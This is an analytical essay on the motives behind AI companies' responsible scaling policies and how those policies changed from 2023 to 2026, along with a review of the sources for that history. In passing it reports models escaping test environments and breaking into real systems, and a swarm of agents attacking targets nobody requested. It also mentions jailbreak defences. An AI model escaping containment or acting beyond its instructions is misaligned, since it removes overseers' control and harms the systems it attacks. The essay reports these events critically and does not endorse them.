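| Publishing shortly before a summit | Expected | Expected | Possible | Anthropic published about six weeks before |
| Asking for binding rules | Only if they hurt rivals or replace harsher ones | Possible | Expected | Altman asked for licences; Christiano and Hubinger wanted laws |
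| Strict rules that outsiders can't easily judge | Unlikely | Useful mainly with expert staff | Expected | Anthropic set detailed rules for testing during training |
| Restraint that brings no credit | Unlikely | Unlikely | Expected | Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 |
| Independent checks | Only under pressure | Useful to a careful company | Expected | Anthropic made no firm promise of outside audits before ASL-4 |

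At Anthropic, most of this is better explained by conviction than by a wish to avoid regulation. The weak provision for outside checks is an exception, although few organisations could have carried them out in 2023. The fifth premise holds for Anthropic in that the company went further than governments were asking. The premise is weaker for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which published their policies only after a rival had done so and officials had asked about the subject. Both also kept more freedom to decide how strictly their policies would bind them, which would be expected if they mainly wanted to satisfy governments or keep up with a competitor.

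The desire for a good reputation is harder to separate from conviction, particularly at Anthropic. The company was recruiting researchers who feared AI, so its founders would have had reason to adopt a strict policy even if they had cared only about hiring. But many of those researchers already feared AI before ChatGPT came out, so part of the reputation Anthropic stood to gain did not depend on the surge.

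## Whether the policies held when conditions changed

In 2023, conviction, reputation and fear of regulation all gave AI companies a reason to publish a scaling policy. These motives later diverged. The US government lost interest in regulating AI, and public alarm returned in 2026.

If the founders' convictions drove the policies, the companies should have kept them even when hardly anyone in power was asking for them, and changed them mainly as they learned more about their models. If public attention or the threat of legislation drove them, the policies should have weakened when the pressure fell and recovered when it returned. This test is imperfect because a founder who sincerely fears AI may still drop a rule he no longer thinks reduces the danger. It therefore matters which rules a company gave up and whether it kept putting resources into the others.

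### Early changes at Anthropic

Anthropic began loosening its policy a year after publishing it. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), after an October 2024 update, a model able to replicate by itself no longer automatically needed ASL-3 safeguards and would only prompt further testing. Anthropic also raised the maximum gap between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold safety buffer.

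The same update widened the policy's exception for emergencies. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections.

Political change is a poor explanation for these revisions, because Anthropic made them before Donald Trump won re-election in November 2024. The company gave technical reasons, saying that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests, and that it no longer thought the replication abilities it had first considered called for ASL-3. The update was not purely a retreat, since it also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

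### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. According to Karnofsky, the company felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. It built classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, without something very similar to the scaling policy. Many departments had to cooperate. Engineers had to run the classifiers cheaply on every relevant request, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and outside companies that offered Claude had to use the same protections. Karnofsky had worked on the policy, so he had a reason to praise it, but he admitted that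 he was unsure the result had been worth the effort.

Anthropic's safeguards are the best evidence from the quiet years that conviction could keep a policy in place. The federal government wasn't asking for them, and they annoyed some paying customers. But Anthropic later described their cost as reasonable, so they don't show what the company would have done if complying had meant stopping work.

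Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet. After an update on 14 May 2025, ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that weapons misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak available to many users than from a stolen model, and that few employees could steal one. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made it in the same month that it had to meet the standard.

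### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The company removed that promise on 24 February 2026. It divided the policy into measures it would take regardless of what its rivals did, and more ambitious measures it recommended for the whole industry. It kept its ASL-3 protections in the first group but moved protection against theft by hostile states to the second.

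Anthropic gave three reasons:

- The thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but neither could it show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because stronger models came out before such studies finished.
- The political climate was against regulation. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had made little headway at the federal level in the United States.
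- No company could meet the highest requirements alone. RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also argued that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore kept a narrower promise to delay. If it had clear evidence that it was well ahead in building an extremely capable model, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. It would also delay if all its relevant competitors had strong safeguards and it had not matched them.

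Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish a risk report on its models every three to six months and a nonbinding roadmap of safety goals. It met one of the goals before the target date of 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), by 6 October it had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks that was meant to match or beat the hundreds of outsiders who searched for them for rewards.

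#### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. People at the company understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once that happened. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could achieve this only by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting its models so much that the effect would be similar.

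He argued that the prospect of having to stop if a model crossed a threshold distorted the company's judgement, because it gave staff a strong reason to find that the model hadn't crossed it. He also expected that, in the politics of the time, a company that paused alone and tried to raise an alarm would look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit.

Karnofsky denied that the company had only just realised that strong government action was unlikely. He called that old news and said the rewrite was mainly meant to correct design flaws. His argument still depends on the political climate, since he acknowledged that the situation might be different with broad political will to slow AI down.

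#### The charge of a broken promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accused the company of breaking promises that people had relied on. He quoted Evan Hubinger, who told a critic in 2023 that the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were very clear. Oliver Habryka said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant that it stated its limits clearly, not that they would never change.

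Some critics did not want Anthropic to keep the promise. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought the company should never have published it and should answer for breaking it. Mowshowitz agreed that admitting the change openly was better than quietly breaking the rule later, but he worried that other companies would now be less willing to accept the downsides of caution.

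Williams and Freund were less troubled that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. They had already doubted that it would pause, and the promise had always been conditional because of the exception for reckless rivals. But they still thought Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was.

The critics are right about trust. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend its policy, but employees who helped write it had encouraged people to treat the pause as a commitment, which made working at Anthropic easier to defend.

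The rewrite also suggests one reason the first version was so strict. Hubinger's plan in 2023 was for governments to turn voluntary policies into law, and Karnofsky recalls that the prospects for strict regulation were then near their peak. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, said after the rewrite that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like". Insiders wrote the promise to pause, apparently in part because they expected governments to impose something similar on everyone. If so, the surge helped make the policy strict even though no official had asked for a pause.

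The two main events of these years, the adoption of costly safeguards in 2025 and the dropping of the promise to pause by 2026, nearly cancel out as evidence about motive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company driven by conviction had a 70 percent chance of adopting the safeguards and a 50 percent chance of dropping the promise, while a company driven by outside pressure had a 40 percent chance of adopting the safeguards and an 80 percent chance of dropping the promise. The combined likelihood ratio is (0.70 / 0.40) × (0.50 / 0.80), or about 1.1, which takes a reader from even odds to only about 52 percent for conviction.

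### The other two companies and the new laws

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their promises depend on what their rivals did about a year before Anthropic's rewrite. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, says the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework's main risk categories.

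Neither company abandoned its framework, and Google DeepMind expanded its own in 2025 to cover misaligned AI, which the first version had left for later. Its safety researchers had reason to want this change, and it came when political pressure was low. But all three companies had now stated in writing that they might not take the most burdensome safety measures if their competitors did not. This is roughly what we would expect if insiders could keep safety on the agenda but could not make their companies accept a large competitive disadvantage.

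Governments soon began to require these documents, so the fact that labs kept them became poor evidence of anyone's motives. Anthropic lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act as rules that require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. It now complies with these rules through a separate document, so its scaling policy remains voluntary.

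Williams and Freund describe the companies' policies as a foundation for these laws. In this case insiders acted first, and lawmakers then made parts of their practice compulsory, much as Barnes and Hubinger had hoped. But Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that no regulation had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause under specified conditions. The European code goes furthest, since a developer that follows it may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, but the developer makes that judgement using its own framework.

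### The return of attention in 2026

On 4 June 2026, a little over three months after dropping its promise to pause even if other labs did not, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. The Inquirer (2026) reported that the company was worried about AI improving so quickly that people might lose control of it. The day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

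Employees took up the same idea in July in the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that competition kept any single company or country from slowing down. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google's head of AI safety, and Amodei (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, which did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

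The signatories were insiders, but they wrote at a tense time. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) linked the letter to a major security incident at OpenAI. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) recounts that models from several companies escaped their test environments that summer and in some cases broke into real systems. These incidents alarmed people inside and outside the companies at about the same time, as GPT-4 may have done in 2023.

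On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that he named two developments that had changed his mind. AI systems were getting better at building their successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought the 2023 call for a pause had been premature because models at the time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. On this account, he acted because of the technology, as Anthropic's founders appear to have done in 2023.

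#### Resignations, a shelved model and the Accord

Some insiders helped to create the public pressure by leaving. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over safety concerns and later spoke at a protest outside its headquarters. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company around the same time. Some of them accused it of pushing the industry towards AI that builds more capable AI. They had more influence on public debate as critics than they could have had as staff. The insiders of 2023 seldom used this form of leverage.

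On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Insiders acted on a test result, which is how a scaling policy is supposed to work. But OpenAI made the decision when attention was already high and a release that went badly would have been especially embarrassing.

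The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, followed on 29 September. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had already committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and that the Accord then advocated similar steps for the whole industry. He had an interest in saying that his company went first, but the dates support him, since he had made the proposal in his September essay. Officials were now taking up a practice that one company had announced, whereas in July 2023 the White House had asked for promises before any company had a scaling policy.

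On 20 October, METR published its review of part of Anthropic's risk report. It tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR, an outside organisation, could make this criticism because Anthropic had introduced risk reports when it rewrote its policy and had shown METR material that it withheld from the public. The policy did not yet require an outside review of Anthropic's models.

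#### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the decision. Johnson adds that the company had postponed some releases until its misuse classifiers improved. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

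No published rule seems to have forced the delay. The policy's remaining promises to hold back cover only special cases, though Anthropic had added in April that it might pause in others. The company had a looser policy than in 2023 but was behaving more cautiously, so its convictions can't be judged by the text of its policy alone.

The delay doesn't prove that Anthropic acted out of conviction. It came less than a month after elections in which voters turned against the AI industry, and eleven days after more than 100 people protested on the day of Anthropic's stock market debut. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the news, so the delay may have cost the company less than it appeared to. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had finished training one generation of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway.

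Amodei still opposed a general pause, but he proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Anthropic itself would try a wait of only 14 days. Other critics thought such delays too short to matter much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

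| Event in 2026 | Who moved first | Pressure already present |
|---|---|---|
| July letter | Employees and leaders | Security incident at OpenAI |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, then the White House | Summer's incidents |
| Resignations | Safety staff | Summer's incidents |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | OpenAI, after its own tests | High public attention |
| METR's review | Anthropic offered access; METR criticised | High public attention |
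| Training delay | Anthropic | Elections, protests and criticism from former allies |

Insiders proposed most of these steps, but nearly all came after incidents that had made AI look more dangerous. The policies regained some force when attention returned, as the outside-pressure explanation predicts. But models were also far more capable than in February, so even someone whose fear of catastrophe hadn't changed would have become more cautious.

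### Creating and sustaining causes

The cause that keeps a policy going may not be the cause that created it, so the reason a policy fails doesn't necessarily show why it was written. Anthropic's founders could have written their policy out of fear in 2023, even if the promise to pause failed in 2026 because governments had not followed.

This objection is right about the policies' origin, since events in 2026 can't change who thought of capability thresholds or when Amodei and Christiano first discussed them. Later events are better evidence of how much the companies were willing to give up, because in 2023 the hardest requirements did not yet apply and the companies could promise to meet them without giving up much.

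Later conduct is also stronger evidence of earlier motives when the same people are still in charge. Amodei and Kaplan still help run Anthropic, so the safeguards of 2025 and the delay of 2026 make it somewhat more likely that their caution in 2023 was sincere. This reasoning is much weaker for OpenAI, because Leike, Kokotajlo and Adler had all left by 2026. Leike had signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee.

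## What the available sources can and cannot show

Most people who have explained why the scaling policies exist had something to gain from their explanation. Founders look better to recruits and customers if they seem to have acted on principle. Critics have a stronger case if the motive was commercial, and some critics run rival companies. People who were involved in 2023 also now know how the policies turned out, which can change what they remember wanting.

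These biases vary with the kind of source, and so do the facts that each kind can establish:

| Kind of source | What it can establish | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and job advertisements from before the policies | That an idea existed by a certain date | Writers promote their own work and may edit it later |
| Acknowledgements in the policies | Whom a company was willing to credit | Courtesy to allies, or a wish to look independent |
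| Change logs | When a rule changed | A company may describe a loosened rule as a refinement |
| Company statements | What a company promised in public | Companies write them for customers, recruits and officials |
| Recollections and interviews | Private conversations and reasons | Hindsight, and loyalty to colleagues |
| Journalism based on leaks | Conduct that a company kept quiet | People who leak documents choose which ones |
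| Court records | Private messages with dates, and sworn testimony | Each side selects what helps it win |
| Securities filings | Ownership, control and business risks at the time of filing | Lawyers write them to protect the company from lawsuits |

Dated documents are good evidence of who had an idea and when, but they seldom show why a company acted on it. In September 2023, for example, METR thought it realistic that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Only Anthropic had published one by then, and OpenAI followed in December. METR may have known that other labs were writing policies, or may just have been hopeful.

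Sources with opposite interests indicate that Microsoft and OpenAI ran a joint safety board, so its existence is about as certain as anything in this history. Microsoft told the British government about the safety board, which made both companies look careful. Tasha McCauley, a director who voted to fire Altman in 2023, testified that he had not told OpenAI's directors about a test of GPT-4 in India that skipped the safety board's review, as Heath reports in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (2026). Her complaint makes sense only if the safety board existed and was supposed to review such tests. How well it worked is still in dispute.

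### Hindsight

Hindsight can quickly affect an account, as it did in a book that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was writing in 2023 and never published. Heath quotes its first chapter, which describes a dinner at Bill Gates's house on 24 August 2022. According to the draft, Altman gave a secret demonstration there of "a forthcoming release of ChatGPT powered by GPT-4".

When ChatGPT came out three months later, it ran on an older model, and it did not get GPT-4 until March 2023. Nadella and his co-author seem to have described the demonstration using the name of the product that later became famous. The date of the dinner is probably right, since they could have checked it in a calendar. But anyone who took the sentence literally would misunderstand what OpenAI was planning that summer. The account of Amodei and Christiano's conversation in "late 2022" comes from a two-year-old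 memory, with no known calendar entry to support it.

### Karnofsky's accounts of 2023 and 2026

In February 2026, Karnofsky listed three goals he had for RSPs in 2023 and said a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He thought METR's original post captured the goals pretty well, so it is fair to check his memory against that post.

Karnofsky and METR agree most closely on the second goal, testing practices that regulators could later adopt. Karnofsky called this a "testbed", and METR had used the same word for the same purpose in 2023. METR also expected outsiders to seek higher standards than developers set for themselves, which fits Karnofsky's recollection that he wanted voluntary policies to be a minimum.

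METR wrote in 2023 that an RSP commits a developer to succeed at protective measures if it wants to keep scaling. Karnofsky's 2026 account of the first goal, getting companies to work hard on safeguards, is softer. He wrote that this goal had never depended on ironclad commitments, only on companies wanting to avoid embarrassment. But METR had wanted the adoption of an RSP to be "a strong and reliable signal" of how a developer would react to danger, and the signal is not very reliable if the developer can drop the promise once it becomes burdensome.

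The third goal, consensus, seems to have changed. In *We're Not Ready*, in October 2023, Karnofsky hoped for wide agreement that pausing under certain conditions would be good. In 2026 he described agreement about risks and safeguards, which is different because people could agree that a model is dangerous without agreeing that anyone should pause.

Readers most disputed Karnofsky's claim about the pause. One pointed to his 2024 paper on if-then commitments, in which developers promise to delay development if necessary, and thought it would be strange if that promise carried the unstated condition "unless others are not delaying". Karnofsky replied that the paper goes on to discuss escape clauses. He added that in 2023 he had written about consensus leading to regulation, which would be an odd emphasis for someone hoping for a voluntary pause. The texts support him on both points. One critic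 complained that other Anthropic employees had called the policy binding but said Karnofsky himself had been consistent, though another reader disagreed.

The people involved probably never had a single shared goal. METR noted in October 2023 that views on pauses varied within its team. Karnofsky acknowledged in a 2026 post that people had understood the goals differently from the start. A senior METR employee replied that they thought the organisation's broad aims had stayed the same, but admitted to a poor memory. The employee also said that METR might once have emphasised conditional commitments more.

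Karnofsky's recollection is therefore good evidence of his own hopes, particularly about regulation, but poor evidence of what Anthropic's staff thought they had promised. He had a reason to play down the pause, but he also admitted wishing that the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. METR's post is also biased, because the team was trying to win over people with very different views of the danger.

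### The New Yorker investigation

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published their investigation of Altman in The New Yorker in April 2026. They conducted interviews and reviewed internal memos, and Farrow said they had also obtained more than 200 pages of documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Reporting on this scale can uncover things no company would announce, such as the test in India.

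Even leaked memos come from people with their own interests. Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who compiled some of them, both later founded AI companies, as Semafor notes in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever prepared his after talking to OpenAI's independent directors, who asked him to collect screenshots that supported what he had told them. He could not remember whether one director or all three had asked. The screenshots may all be genuine, but he gathered them for one side of a dispute.

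The reporters' article, which they discussed with Klonick in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026), is about whether Altman can be trusted. Evidence about his honesty is relevant to whether OpenAI followed its own review procedures, but much less relevant to who wanted the Preparedness Framework.

McCauley's testimony supports the article's account of the India test, but the two may not be independent. The reporters could have interviewed her or read her deposition, parts of which became public before the trial, so the two accounts may both come from her. The article also influenced the trial, since Musk's lawyer brought it up while cross-examining Altman, according to Lopatto (2026).

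### *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and paid for much of its early work, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of betraying its nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. In May the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

Each side accused the other of using safety as a cover. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk presented himself as a leading advocate for AI safety, while OpenAI argued that he had been content with a for-profit company when he thought he could control it. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman also accused him of wanting to profit from the company. Musk owned a competing AI company, so he would have gained from the case even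 if his concern for safety was sincere.

The trial produced little about scaling policies. Before it began, the judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes the exhibits released by 1 May, most of them from 2015 to 2020. None is a draft, memo or set of minutes about the Preparedness Framework. This absence is weak evidence that no such document exists, because the list covers only the first days of the trial and the lawsuit concerned OpenAI's nonprofit mission.

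The exhibits are more useful on what OpenAI's founders believed before ChatGPT. In October 2015 Altman suggested to Musk that they start a Safety Board as the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. A month later he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. This goes further than the worry he had expressed that May, although it includes no test for deciding what is dangerous. The emails are private and dated, but Altman may still have written them to persuade. In the October email he also suggested that Musk commit $100 million, and a promise of safety was a good way to raise money from someone who feared AI.

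Some exhibits contain hearsay. In 2017 Musk's aide Shivon Zilis told him that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked" by OpenAI's move towards profit and might give more if it remained a nonprofit. The document proves that Zilis wrote this. It doesn't prove that Karnofsky held these views, because the account reached Musk through Altman and Zilis, who were both involved in a negotiation with him.

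Testimony under oath has other weaknesses:

- McCauley answered "Yes" when a lawyer asked whether Altman's "misrepresentation" about a safety review had contributed to his firing. She confirmed the incident, but the lawyer had chosen the word.
- Zilis's answers in court often differed slightly from those in her deposition, as Field and Lopatto (2026) observed.
- David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, said a board should not accept the release of a model without a safety review. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove this had happened, according to Piedmont Exedra.

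Still, two details in the depositions bear on the insider explanation. Helen Toner, another former director, said that after OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to its board in summer 2022, fellow director Adam D'Angelo took his duties more seriously because the technology seemed to be advancing. She also discussed the board's attempts to add a director with AI safety expertise, and Heath lists Christiano and Ajeya Cotra among the people it considered. So at least one director seems to have reacted to GPT-4 before the public saw it, and the board knew of Christiano, ARC's founder. Toner described these events about three years later, after leaving the board in a bitter dispute, but neither detail does much to support her side.

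### Anthropic's filing to go public

Before its stock market debut in November 2026, Anthropic had to file a registration statement, a document describing its business and the risks to investors. Investors can sue over false statements in it, so its account of ownership and control deserves more trust than a blog post. But the law does not require the company to explain why its board approved a safety policy three years earlier.

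Lawyers also have good reason to list every danger they can think of, because a company that has warned its investors is harder to sue. A warning about catastrophic AI in a filing is therefore weak evidence that the founders fear a catastrophe. A warning that the company may delay products for safety reasons would be somewhat better evidence, since it could discourage investors, but it would describe the company's intentions in 2026, after Anthropic had removed its original promise to pause.

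### Missing documents

No internal draft, board minutes or dated decision memo is public for any of the three companies' first policies. Anthropic's board had to approve its policy, so the minutes could show when directors first discussed it and what reasons they gave. Board minutes would probably be less useful for OpenAI. Toner testified that the company routinely left directors uninformed and that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Messages between Altman and the Preparedness team would be better evidence. For Google DeepMind, the best evidence would be whatever its researchers sent to Google's executives to get the framework approved.

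The public sources also don't include notes of private conversations between officials and the companies. If a minister's office had pressed Anthropic for a policy in July 2023, the public evidence might look the same. This gap biases the evidence towards the insider explanation, because safety researchers discuss their ideas on public forums, while officials usually make their requests in private.

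Differences in how much insiders publish also affect which of them get the credit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people at ARC Evals and Google DeepMind each had ten serious discussions about capability thresholds before ChatGPT came out. Each discussion had a 30 percent chance of later being described publicly by ARC's staff, or a 2 percent chance by Google DeepMind's. On average, the public record would include three of ARC's discussions and 0.2 of Google DeepMind's. A historian would probably conclude that ARC had the idea alone, although both groups had discussed it equally often.

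There is some evidence of this at OpenAI, where outside demands for information revealed safety plans older than its published policy would suggest. Its safety board with Microsoft became public after a government asked companies about their policies. Altman's plan for a "second key" came out in a lawsuit involving a former co-founder, which also revealed that the company had skipped reviews. Google DeepMind has not had to disclose internal records in the same way, so its insiders may have started work on thresholds well before the first public sign of it in 2023.
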